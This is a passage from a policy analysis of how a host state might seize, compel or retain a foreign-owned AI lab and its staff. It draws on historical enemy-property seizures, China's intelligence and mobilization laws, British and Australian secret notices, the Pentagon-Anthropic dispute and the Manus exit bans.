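Congress closed that gap in December 1941, shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor, by letting the President take title to property belonging to any foreign country or national, including those of neutral states. The best-known seizure under this wider power was of General Aniline and Film (GAF), a large maker of dyes and photographic film.

GAF existed partly because the earlier seizure had not made American firms independent of German innovations. *I. G. Farben in America* describes how American firms still needed those innovations in the 1920s and the Germans wanted their American dye markets back, so the two sides combined their interests in a business that became GAF. It included Bayer's old factory at Rensselaer. An American company had bought the dye business there after the First World War and then gone into partnership with Bayer. Bayer merged into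 the German chemical group I.G. Farben, which later gained control. When the government seized GAF in 1942, it took the Rensselaer factory for the second time in 24 years.

Interhandel, a holding company in Basel, owned the GAF shares on paper. The American government said they really belonged to I.G. Farben, or that the German company controlled GAF in some other way, according to the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*. Interhandel said it had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940. The Swiss authorities provisionally blocked Interhandel's assets while they investigated, according to the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959). They eventually accepted the company's account, but the American government did not.

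Interhandel sued in the American courts in 1948. The judge ordered it to produce its bank's records, but Swiss secrecy law prevented this, and he dismissed the suit. In October 1957 Switzerland went to the International Court of Justice to demand the return of GAF, which Time then called a "$163 million company". In 1959 the international court found the Swiss application inadmissible because Interhandel could still pursue its case in the United States, where the Supreme Court had just revived the suit. The two sides settled in 1963, and the American government sold GAF to the public in 1965. Interhandel received more than $100 million of the proceeds.

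The American government therefore kept control of a company with a neutral owner for over twenty years, even though a friendly government objected and took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Interhandel eventually received a lot of money, but if GAF had been an AI lab, the payment would have come long after the host state had gained whatever advantage the lab could give it.

### What the patents were worth

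The First World War seizures allow a better test of how much the seizing country benefited, because the United States took patents in some fields of chemistry and not in others. Moser and Voena used this variation to study compulsory licensing, in which a government lets firms use a patent without its owner's consent.

Moser and Voena collected 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemicals, which the patent office divided into 7,248 subclasses. The Chemical Foundation had licensed 727 German-owned patents in 336 of these subclasses, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Moser and Voena compared the postwar rise in patenting by American inventors in those 336 subclasses with the rise in the others. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in all the subclasses, so a larger rise in the licensed ones would suggest that the licences caused the difference.

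American inventors received 0.151 more patents a year per licensed subclass, an increase of roughly 20 to 25 percent. Across the 336 subclasses, that is at most about 50 extra patents a year, because the same patent can appear in several subclasses. The gain was larger where firms had taken out more licences or where the German patents were newer. Moser and Voena did not find the same pattern among French inventors, who had no access to the licences.

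Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena accounted for this by using the patents that were available for licensing, whether or not anyone licensed them, and the results held. The size of the effect is less certain. When they counted each patent only in its main subclass, the average gain fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, though each additional licence still had a clear effect.

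The timing matters most for breakout. The full effect on American patenting took eight or nine years to appear, and it lasted through the 1930s. Moser and Voena think American firms spent most of the delay learning to make the German products. Their results for Du Pont, an American explosives company that had moved into dyes, are consistent with this. Each licence Du Pont held was associated with about four times as many additional Du Pont patents as a licence that went to another firm. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Du Pont may have sought licences in fields it already planned to work in.

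New patents are an imperfect measure of what a host state would want, because a state attempting a breakout needs to reproduce existing technology before it can improve on it. American firms were already making dyes and drugs in large quantities by 1919, before the Foundation had issued many licences. Good quality was harder to achieve, and the difficult German products took much longer to reproduce.

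The seizure also did little harm to German research. *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) examines the German side of the episode. The 2015 version of the paper covers 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930, sorted into 212 fields. The Foundation had licensed at least one German-owned patent in 101 of those fields. The paper uses a wider count of licensed patents than Moser and Voena did, 1,246 in all.

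After 1918, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in a field with licences than in a field without them, an increase of 28 percent. Baten and colleagues suggest that the threat of competition pushed German firms to invent more, and the effect was strongest in fields that previously had little competition. Part of the increase may have been strategic patenting of minor inventions. The increase was 17 percent among patents that owners thought worth renewing for at least five years.

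The Americans had taken the patents, but most of the chemists were still in Germany with their laboratories and kept inventing. If a host state seized an AI company's lab while the company's best people and main cluster were elsewhere, the state would likewise have to catch up with a competitor that was still moving ahead.

### What the patents left out

A patent is supposed to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to use it, but the German patents often did not. In 1923, during the Chemical Foundation litigation, a court heard that Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, had tried to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent and failed (Steen, cited in Moser and Voena).

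Ammonia was a bigger problem. The German company BASF had developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Germany needed it for explosives and fertiliser. BASF left critical information out of its patent application, and Moser and Voena report that American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Baten and colleagues count 108 licensed patents in the German patent office's ammonia class, so lack of legal permission was not the obstacle.

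The American government also spent about $100 million on wartime plants for turning nitrogen from the air into usable compounds, according to *Nitrogen, Its Fixation, Its Uses in Peace and War*, an essay written soon after the war, when the plants were idle. One of them, in Alabama, was built to use a version of the Haber process but never worked properly. The largest used a different process that did work, so it was probably idle mostly because wartime demand had ended.

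The delay also had a commercial reason. Travis (2021), a historian of the ammonia industry, points out that the United States needed synthetic ammonia less than Europe did because it could use by-products of coke ovens and nitrate from Chile. When Du Pont entered the business, it relied on a process from the Italian engineer Luigi Casale and obtained the American rights in 1927 only after aggressive litigation. The ammonia case shows that a host can hold the patents and still lack a working process, but the process was probably easier to learn than the length of the delay suggests.

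The evidence on dyes is clearer because American firms badly wanted to make them and spent heavily trying. Steen describes how Du Pont put tens of millions of dollars of its wartime profits into dyes. Managers complained that they could not learn from the German patents how to make a product that would sell, and they found details by trial and error, such as stirring a vat five revolutions a minute faster. Smaller firms that could not afford the mistakes regularly failed.

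Du Pont had more than the patents to work from. In November 1916 it agreed to share secrets with Levinstein, a British dye maker that had bought a German company's confiscated factory in England. Even with access to knowledge from a working plant, Du Pont needed years of experiments before it could make indigo, the blue dye for navy uniforms. The historians Hounshell and Smith, whom Moser and Voena quote, blame the company's haste, since it hoped to learn within months a craft that German firms had built up over sixty or seventy years.

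Sterling Products, an American company, bought Bayer's seized American assets in December 1918 for about $5.3 million. Although Sterling owned Bayer's American factory and trademarks, it agreed in 1923 that its subsidiary Winthrop would share its profits equally with Bayer in return for technical help in making the drugs.

Du Pont looked for people who had done the work before. In February 1921, Cologne authorities issued warrants for four Bayer employees who had signed contracts with Du Pont, accusing them of betraying trade secrets. According to *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, a news agency report, Dutch officials also seized a trunk of documents and drawings at the border. Two of the four, Joseph Flachslaender and Otto Runge, had already reached the United States. Flachslaender denied bringing any papers or formulas and said his Bayer contract had run out.

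According to *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, Du Pont said it had hired the two men to help put the seized patents into practice, because many patent records were incomplete or misleading and only a German chemist could make them work. It added that American chemists had already solved most of the problems and mainly needed workers with manufacturing experience. Du Pont was defending itself against a charge of theft, so it had a reason to exaggerate how useless the patents were. But its willingness to risk an international scandal to get these men supports the point that the patents alone were not enough.

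Some of the expertise was already in the United States, where German firms had employed technical and sales staff for decades, many of them of German descent. When imports collapsed and anti-German feeling rose, many of these employees found jobs in the new American industry without the government having to compel them, as Steen describes in *Confiscated commerce*. The 400 researchers in the test case are in a similar position, but they know how to do the central work of the business, whereas most of the importers' staff knew how to sell and use imported products.

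By 1930 the United States had its own synthetic organic chemicals industry. Steen's *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry* credits a combined effort by firms, universities and the government, with confiscation only one part of it. Very high tariffs kept German competitors out, and war production had trained a pool of chemists. Even so, American firms never matched the Germans in dyes, and that part of the industry shrank after the tariffs came down in the 1960s. They did better with newer products such as plastics and, later, nylon. The confiscated patents helped, but building the industry also took more than a decade and a great deal of money.

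A host state that obtained a lab's model weights and training code would be better off than Du Pont was with a German dye patent. The weights and code are the working product and tools, while a patent is a description that its owner often wrote to reveal as little as possible. In the test case, however, the best weights are in the home state.

### Wartime powers today

The Trading with the Enemy Act is still in force, but Congress narrowed it in 1977. Except for the embargo on Cuba, a president can now use the act's main powers only in wartime, and the United States last declared war in 1942. For other emergencies, Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. A freeze stops the owner from selling or using the property but does not transfer title to the government.

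Congress added a power to confiscate in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The president can use it when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only against the property of those who took part or helped. President Bush used it in 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money. In 2024 Congress also let the president confiscate Russian state assets to help Ukraine, although the United States was not at war with Russia. That law does not cover private companies, but it shows that a legislature can authorize confiscation without a war.

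Other countries have similar laws. Britain's Trading with the Enemy Act 1939 is still in force and applies to states at war with Britain. Under India's Enemy Property Act of 1968, a custodian still holds property that belonged to people who moved to Pakistan, and a 2017 amendment bars their heirs from inheriting it, even if the heirs are Indian citizens.

International law has also become less permissive than the American courts were in the 1920s. In 2004, a claims commission that Eritrea and Ethiopia had set up after their 1998–2000 war accepted that a state at war has broad powers to freeze and control the enemy's private property. But it said that the state must protect the property and eventually return it or decide what happens to it through a post-war agreement. On that view, a host state could run an enemy-owned lab during the war but could not simply keep it.

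Wartime seizure powers rarely apply when the host and home states are at peace and have both signed a restraint agreement, because there is no war, attack or enemy. The host would have to rely on the peacetime law of expropriation or pass a new law, which would be public. It could declare a national emergency and freeze the lab, but a freeze alone would not entitle it to put the lab to work.

If the two states went to war, the host could seize the lab quickly and with a good legal basis. But a restraint agreement between them probably would not survive, and the other parties would already be watching for a breakout. The parent company would probably have cut off the lab's access to its main cluster as the crisis grew, much as the blockade had cut the German firms off from their American customers more than two years before Congress acted.

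A host state at war with a third country would have more room to use wartime powers against a lab whose home state was neutral. It could claim that the lab's registered owner was a front for the enemy, as the United States did with GAF. AI companies have investors from many countries, so a government determined to seize a lab might find a suspicious shareholder to support the claim. The home state would object, but Switzerland's objections did not get GAF back, and the host would control the lab during the dispute.

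## Ordering a lab to cooperate: China's National Intelligence Law and similar powers

Any seizure alerts the owner, so a host state might prefer to give the lab's managers or researchers a secret order. China's National Intelligence Law is the best-known law that could support such an order. It imposes a duty to help the intelligence agencies and to keep quiet about it. Several Western governments pointed to the law when they restricted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, so most of the argument about it concerns what a Chinese company might do abroad. A foreign-owned lab in China is the reverse case, and some points that mattered a great deal for Huawei matter less there.

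### What the law requires

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has 32 short articles. An amendment in 2018 only updated a list of government departments. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, listed the 2018 version as the latest in March 2026.

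Article 7, the most quoted article, requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in Tanner (2017), *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. They must also protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the agencies, when lawfully carrying out intelligence work, call on organizations and citizens for the help they need. Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing and security law, translates the verb for "call on" as "demand", while *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, from Canada's intelligence service, uses "request". The Chinese word, *yaoqiu*, can mean either, but an official who uses it about a legal duty probably means "demand".

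Under Article 16, officers who have approval and show their credentials may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or obtain files, materials and objects. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment if necessary. They must return what they take, pay for its use and compensate the owner for losses. Article 12, which is milder, lets the agencies establish cooperative relationships with individuals and organizations and entrust work to them.

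The law's limits on these powers are general. Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations (Article 8). Officers may not exceed their authority or leak trade secrets (Article 19), and anyone may report them if they do (Article 27).

The National Intelligence Law's penalties are lighter than its reputation suggests. Under Article 28, a person who obstructs intelligence work faces discipline at work, a warning, or up to 15 days' detention, and can be prosecuted if the conduct is a crime. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work. Neither article includes a fine or any penalty designed for companies, so a multinational's local managers and staff bear most of the risk.

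### Whom it binds

The law does not define "organization". A May 2017 draft included enterprises and social groups in its list of those required to help, but the final text mentions only "organizations" and "citizens". Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law, although he doubts that the change helped foreign businesses much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, thinks they dropped the list so that no kind of organization could claim it had been left out. Her reading fits the text better, because a company is an organization in the ordinary sense of the word.

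Carlsson concludes that the National Intelligence Law covers foreign companies established in China but not their foreign parents. She relies partly on a rule under the Counter-Espionage Law, but her conclusion does not depend on it, because a subsidiary that a foreign company sets up in China is normally a Chinese legal person, whoever owns the shares. Under the National Intelligence Law, Beijing could therefore give an order to the lab but not to its foreign parent.

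The law's articles differ in which individuals they cover. Articles 7 and 14 refer to citizens, which means Chinese nationals. Articles 16 and 17 refer to individuals, so officers may also question a foreign researcher in the lab and requisition a foreigner's car or phone. Tanner points out that the law gives the person being questioned no right to refuse. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals whom American firms employ in China to help with intelligence work.

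The duty may also apply to Chinese citizens abroad, as Carlsson reads the law. That would include a Chinese researcher at the parent's headquarters who has much better access to the main cluster than anyone in Beijing. The Chinese authorities have less leverage over someone in California or London, unless that person has relatives or property in China. Carlsson adds that for people with such ties, citizenship may not matter much.

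### The dispute over its meaning

Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the American telecoms regulator in May 2018. In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) presented four of the opinion's claims alongside other lawyers' replies.

The opinion's main claim was that Huawei had no duty to build secret access into its networks, because no law empowers the authorities to demand it. The National Intelligence Law never mentions such access, but Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate with the intelligence services. Tanner reads the law as a move from "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 mostly required companies to prevent spying, whereas the 2017 law obliges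 them to assist the agencies' own work. Tanner's reading is more convincing, because a general duty to provide necessary support does not have to name each act that might count as support.

The second disagreement is over the safeguards. Zhong Lun argued that agents cannot compel a company to act against its legitimate interests. Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, has also relied on Article 8 to argue that the law does not oblige companies to spy. These safeguards would offer more protection if a company could enforce them before it had to comply. Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it, and thought that companies might only be able to complain to the agencies themselves. An unnamed partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang the same, and said no company had ever brought such a case. Zhong Lun replied that the absence of published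 precedents is normal because such cases are rare. Yang reported no public example of a company that had refused such a request and stayed in China. She did report that Yahoo gave the authorities information about the emails of a journalist, Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005.

It is also unclear what "intelligence work" covers. Article 11 directs the agencies to gather information about foreign-backed acts that endanger China, which sounds like counter-espionage and would leave out most of what an AI lab does. Article 2 is much broader and lists protecting sustainable economic and social development among the purposes of intelligence work. Tanner thinks this puts virtually any issue within the law's scope. A narrow reading of Article 11 is reasonable, but Article 10 lets the agencies use any lawful means their work requires, at home or abroad, and nobody outside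 the state can enforce the narrow reading.

The National Intelligence Law punishes obstruction but does not define it, so a manager's refusal to help might not count. China's counter-espionage rules are stricter. According to *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an article on the Australian policy site The Strategist, they treat refusing to give legally required assistance as an intention to obstruct. Those rules cover only counter-espionage work, but an agency could probably describe an investigation of a foreign-owned AI lab that way.

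Several scholars think the law's text matters less than either side assumes. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote a detailed reply to the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019. *Huawei* (2019), a blog post on his reply, quotes his view that China "does not recognize any limits to government power" and that officials have many means of pressure besides prosecution. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist who runs a site that translates Chinese laws, has argued that critics read too much into the wording of the 2017 law, but he thinks this makes little difference because the Chinese authorities face so few checks whatever a statute provides. *Lawfare by proxy*, from Sinopsis, a research project very critical of the Chinese government, describes the law as putting existing practice into writing.

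Scholars disagree. By Clarke's own account, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei. Sinopsis also disputes the independence of the Zhong Lun opinion because one of its two authors is a Communist Party member. Sinopsis adds that Clifford Chance, the London firm that reviewed the opinion, said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. These are good reasons to doubt that the opinion is neutral advice, but they do not show that it misreads the text.

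In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the FCC found that Beijing could use legal pressure, such as the intelligence law, or political pressure through subsidies, unions and threats. A foreign company is less exposed to some of this than Huawei, because it may not depend on Chinese subsidies and can close the lab and leave, though its Chinese staff can't leave so easily. Much of the Huawei debate was about the law's effect abroad, which hardly matters for a lab in China. A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs tried to reassure foreign governments by saying that Beijing asks its companies to obey local laws abroad, but inside China the intelligence law is itself local law.

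### Files, access and new research

An intelligence officer who wanted to use the lab could ask its staff to hand over files, give access to systems the lab can reach, or do new research for the state. Chinese law supports these three demands to very different degrees.

The power to take files is the clearest, because Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law names them. Officers can take what they want from a server room without much help from the company. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. An organization that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), and the responsible staff can be fined smaller amounts. These powers would let the host state copy the training code, experiment records and any models on the lab's own machines. In the test case, those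 machines do not hold the weights of the company's best models.

To get those weights, an officer would need a researcher with access to the main cluster to copy them or share a login. Article 14 arguably covers this, since giving a password would seem to count as "assistance". Tanner notes that the Cybersecurity Law also obliges network operators to cooperate with the police and state security agencies. According to WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, the National Security Law of 2015 requires companies to give security agencies "necessary support and assistance". Pieke, of the German research institute MERICS, criticised Huawei's legal analysis for leaving out this law, which he considers the key part of the framework.

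Pieke also thinks the state can press companies and individuals to give access "where it is technically possible", a condition that matters more for an AI lab than the wording of any statute. If a parent company lets its Beijing researchers run a model but not download it, they cannot hand over a copy, the most useful form of access, even under order. They could still use their logins to run experiments for the state on the parent's cluster until someone noticed the unexplained use of computing time.

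The law gives the weakest support to an order to do new research. Article 12 lets an agency entrust work to people with whom it has a cooperative relationship, which sounds more like an agreement than a command. Article 14 can require help with intelligence work, but training a frontier model for a national programme is not intelligence work in the usual sense. The authorities could stretch the term, and Chinese courts are unlikely to stop them. Enforcement would be the greater difficulty. Officials can easily check whether a manager has unlocked a door, but they would struggle to prove that a researcher had withheld a good idea, and detaining her for fifteen days would not improve her work. To get useful research, the state would need staff who chose to stay and contribute, or it would have to combine an exit ban with good reasons to cooperate.

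### Keeping the lab's work in China

Chinese law is better suited to stopping a lab from sending its work to its parent company than to making it produce something new. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence. According to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies, the definition now includes illegally providing foreigners with other documents, data, materials or items of concern to national security.

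The guide describes a case that shows how broadly officials can apply such terms. The former manager of an agricultural company sold five types of parent rice seed to an organization that turned out to be a front for foreign spies. The secrecy authorities classified the seeds as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Anhui province sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. The authorities would have little trouble classifying model weights that the lab had trained in Beijing the same way. Sending the weights to headquarters could then be a crime, even though the company owned them. Export controls could have the same effect more openly. China Law & Practice (2026) reported in October that China would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including some in AI and chips, for national security reasons.

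The parent's precautions might also put local managers at risk. Suppose the home state bans technology exports to China, and headquarters tells the Beijing manager to wipe the lab's servers and close its accounts. China has rules against carrying out foreign measures that it considers improper. Morgan Lewis' *China's Counter-Sanctions Framework Raises More Questions for Multinational Companies* (2026) discusses a recent one, Decree 835, which targets those who implement or promote such measures. The law firm thinks companies can no longer rely on complying quietly with American requirements. Another law firm, Han Kun, reads China's earlier blocking rules as covering the Chinese subsidiaries and offices of multinationals. A manager who obeyed headquarters might break Chinese law. The parent would do better to keep little of value on the lab's servers and to close the accounts itself from the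 home state.

### China's mobilization law

The National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 reaches further than the intelligence law, although the government can use its strongest powers only after an open decision to mobilize. If a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security makes mobilization necessary, the legislature's standing committee decides on it and the president issues the order. The state may then requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and materials. Every organization and individual must accept this, and the law does not exempt foreign owners. Owners are due compensation for loss or damage. This power would clearly cover the lab's 2,000 chips.

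The law also requires organizations assigned to convert to military production to organize the research as well as the manufacturing, which would give the state a better legal basis for telling a lab what to work on than the intelligence law does. However, these assignments generally rest on plans and preparations made in peacetime, so a foreign AI lab is unlikely to have one without its parent knowing. The law also requires male citizens aged 18 to 60 and female citizens aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with exemptions for some jobs. It defines that service as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep order, so training an AI model would count only if the state called it support for the armed forces.

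A public mobilization would warn the parent and every other party to the restraint agreement. The law would therefore help a government that had already decided to break out openly, but not one that wanted to keep the lab's outside connections working. Some of the law's preparatory duties apply in peacetime, including surveys of existing resources, which a government could use to learn quietly what a lab has.

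### Britain's secret notices

Democracies also give secret orders to foreign companies. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help carry out surveillance warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, which can bind a company outside Britain. The recipient needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

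Press reports in February 2025 said that the government had secretly used this power the month before to demand that Apple provide access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. Instead of building that access, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain and challenged the demand at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the bare details of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Press reports in October described a new demand limited to British users.

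The order stayed secret for only about a month, and Apple, its customers and its home government all pushed back. But Apple itself received the notice and wanted to resist it. British telecoms companies, by contrast, had complied with secret directions that ministers gave them under an earlier law, the Telecommunications Act 1984. The intelligence agencies used these directions to collect phone records in bulk for more than a decade before the government admitted it in November 2015. An order is much more likely to stay secret if the people who receive it are willing to obey it. In an AI lab, the local manager may be willing even if the parent company is not.

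The Act probably gives the British state enough power to obtain an AI lab's files. An intelligence agency can get a warrant on national security grounds to interfere with computers and copy information from them, and telecommunications operators must help. The definition of an operator is wide enough that a company with its own network in Britain might qualify. Ministers can also issue a national security notice requiring an operator in Britain to take steps the ministers consider necessary, including providing services or facilities to an intelligence agency. A minister might argue that this covers computing power, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers several hundred researchers and the direction of their work.

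### Australia's assistance law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 distinguishes between using an ability that a company already has and building a new one. An agency can ask for voluntary help through a technical assistance request, or compel a company to use its existing abilities through a technical assistance notice. To make a company build a new ability, the attorney-general must issue a technical capability notice, with the agreement of the communications minister and normally after 28 days of consultation.

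The act covers a very wide range of technology providers, including foreign ones with a single user in Australia. The original penalties were fines of up to about A$10 million for companies that refused to comply, and up to five years in prison for anyone who revealed a notice without authority. Agencies can use the act to safeguard national security, among other purposes.

A capability notice is the closest of these powers to an order to do new technical work. However, the work must help an agency perform its functions, and the act limits the kinds of help a notice can demand. It also forbids notices that would create a systemic weakness, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. An order to train a frontier model would not fit easily within any of these limits. In the first years after 2018, agencies relied on voluntary requests, and the government reported no capability notices.

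During the debate over Australia's bill, critics feared that an agency could order an individual engineer to alter a company's product without telling the employer. The Australian government denied this and said that notices would go to companies. An order to a foreign-owned lab as a company can reach the parent's lawyers, who can challenge it and restrict the lab's access. If the order went to one engineer and disclosing it were a crime, the parent might never find out. Article 7 of the Chinese law places its duty to cooperate on citizens as well as organizations, so it allows orders to individual employees, which the Australian government said its own law did not allow.

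### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A home state can press an AI company harder than a host state can. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company a few days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would cut it off as a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

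The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. It covers foreign-owned companies in the United States as well as American ones. The act also lets the government demand information, and in 2023 the Biden administration used that power to make AI developers report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump dropped that requirement in 2025.

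Lawyers disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. The government had a plausible case for ordering a product that Anthropic already sold, perhaps on different terms. An order to retrain the model without its restrictions would have been harder to defend. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never offered such a model. The act therefore gives more support to a demand for an existing model than to a demand for new research.

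The government did not test this. When Anthropic refused, the government chose to stop buying from the company rather than order it to cooperate. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The courts have not yet made a final decision on the label.

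That may have been for political reasons, and it is a single case, so it does not prove that compulsion would have failed. Apple's refusal in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone is also inconclusive. A judge had ordered Apple to help, but the government dropped the case when it found another way in. Courts in both disputes could at least hear the company's objections, though this took time that a government in a hurry might not have. A legislature can also change the law after a company wins in court. Yang recalls that Microsoft won an appeal against an American demand for data it kept in Dublin, and Congress then required companies to hand over such data.

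The Defense Production Act also expressly excludes employment contracts from its power to put government orders first. The president could have ordered Anthropic to supply a model, but the act gave him no power to stop the company's engineers from resigning.

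## Keeping staff in the country and winning over local managers

A host state can take files with a warrant, but most of what it would want from the lab in the test case is the knowledge of 400 employees, who could resign and fly home. An exit ban would keep them in the country, but the state would still have to force them to work, which few legal systems allow in peacetime, or persuade them to.

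In recent years, China has stopped people from leaving the country, and the owners of at least one foreign-backed company there have lost control of a local manager. The best-documented exit bans on AI specialists come from the dispute over Manus.

### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 under Xiao Hong. More than 3.5 million people applied for early access before the launch in March 2025, according to the news agency AFP. Two months later the American investor Benchmark led a funding round that valued the company at nearly $500 million.

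American officials then began to investigate Benchmark under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI. A source told AFP that Butterfly Effect had planned to move only a small team to Singapore, but moved everything mainly because of the investigation. In mid-2025 the company laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, relocated its core people and blocked Chinese users.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

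In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where both were based. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel inside the country. Bloomberg and Reuters were both relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the bans.

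On 27 April an NDRC office that reviews foreign investment prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had complied with the law. Gordon (2026) points out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that undoing it was awkward because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors had been paid.

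From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. It also told its own employees not to start new work on Manus. In August Manus announced the separation and said it had to delete some users' data dating from after the purchase to satisfy regulators, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, which had sold their shares to Meta, reportedly bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus resumed independent operations under its three founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

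The founders regained their freedom to travel at about the same time. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the bans and that regulators had promised not to interfere with Manus's operations once it had separated from Meta, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September.

### What China got out of it

China ended American ownership of the team about four months after the order and drew the company closer to China. In October Manus raised more than $500 million, mostly Chinese money, at a valuation of $4 billion, and advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that the company is also building products for the Chinese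 market and working with Chinese model developers. But its overseas headquarters stayed in Singapore, where it still had more than 100 staff in December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

No press report says that China gained any of Meta's own technology, though Manus staff may well have learned something useful. They had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and worked for the company for about five months before Meta cut them off from its data systems. Nor does any report say that officials told the founders what to work on. Manus would have been of little use to a state attempting a breakout, because it has no large model of its own. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, told Lianhe Zaobao that its value lies in making existing frontier models more useful and cheaper to run.

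It is hard to tell how much the exit bans contributed. They kept Xiao and Ji, two of the people any buyback would need, in China. Officials lifted the bans once the separation was under way or complete, which suggests they were using them to bargain. But Beijing had other ways to press Meta, which earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from advertisers based in China. Meta might have given up the company even if Xiao and Ji had been free to leave.

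The lab and most of its staff were in Singapore, and Meta's headquarters is in California, so China was neither the host state nor quite the home state. The company had started in China and its parent was still registered there, according to AFP, so China behaved like a former home state trying to keep a company from leaving. Singapore said that nobody had broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

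Manus is an imperfect guide to the test case. The NDRC could hold Xiao and Ji only because they had come to Beijing, and it could not hold their colleagues in Singapore. A host state would have everyone on its territory from the start. But China was taking a team away from a foreign owner and did not need that owner's systems, whereas a breakout state would need them.

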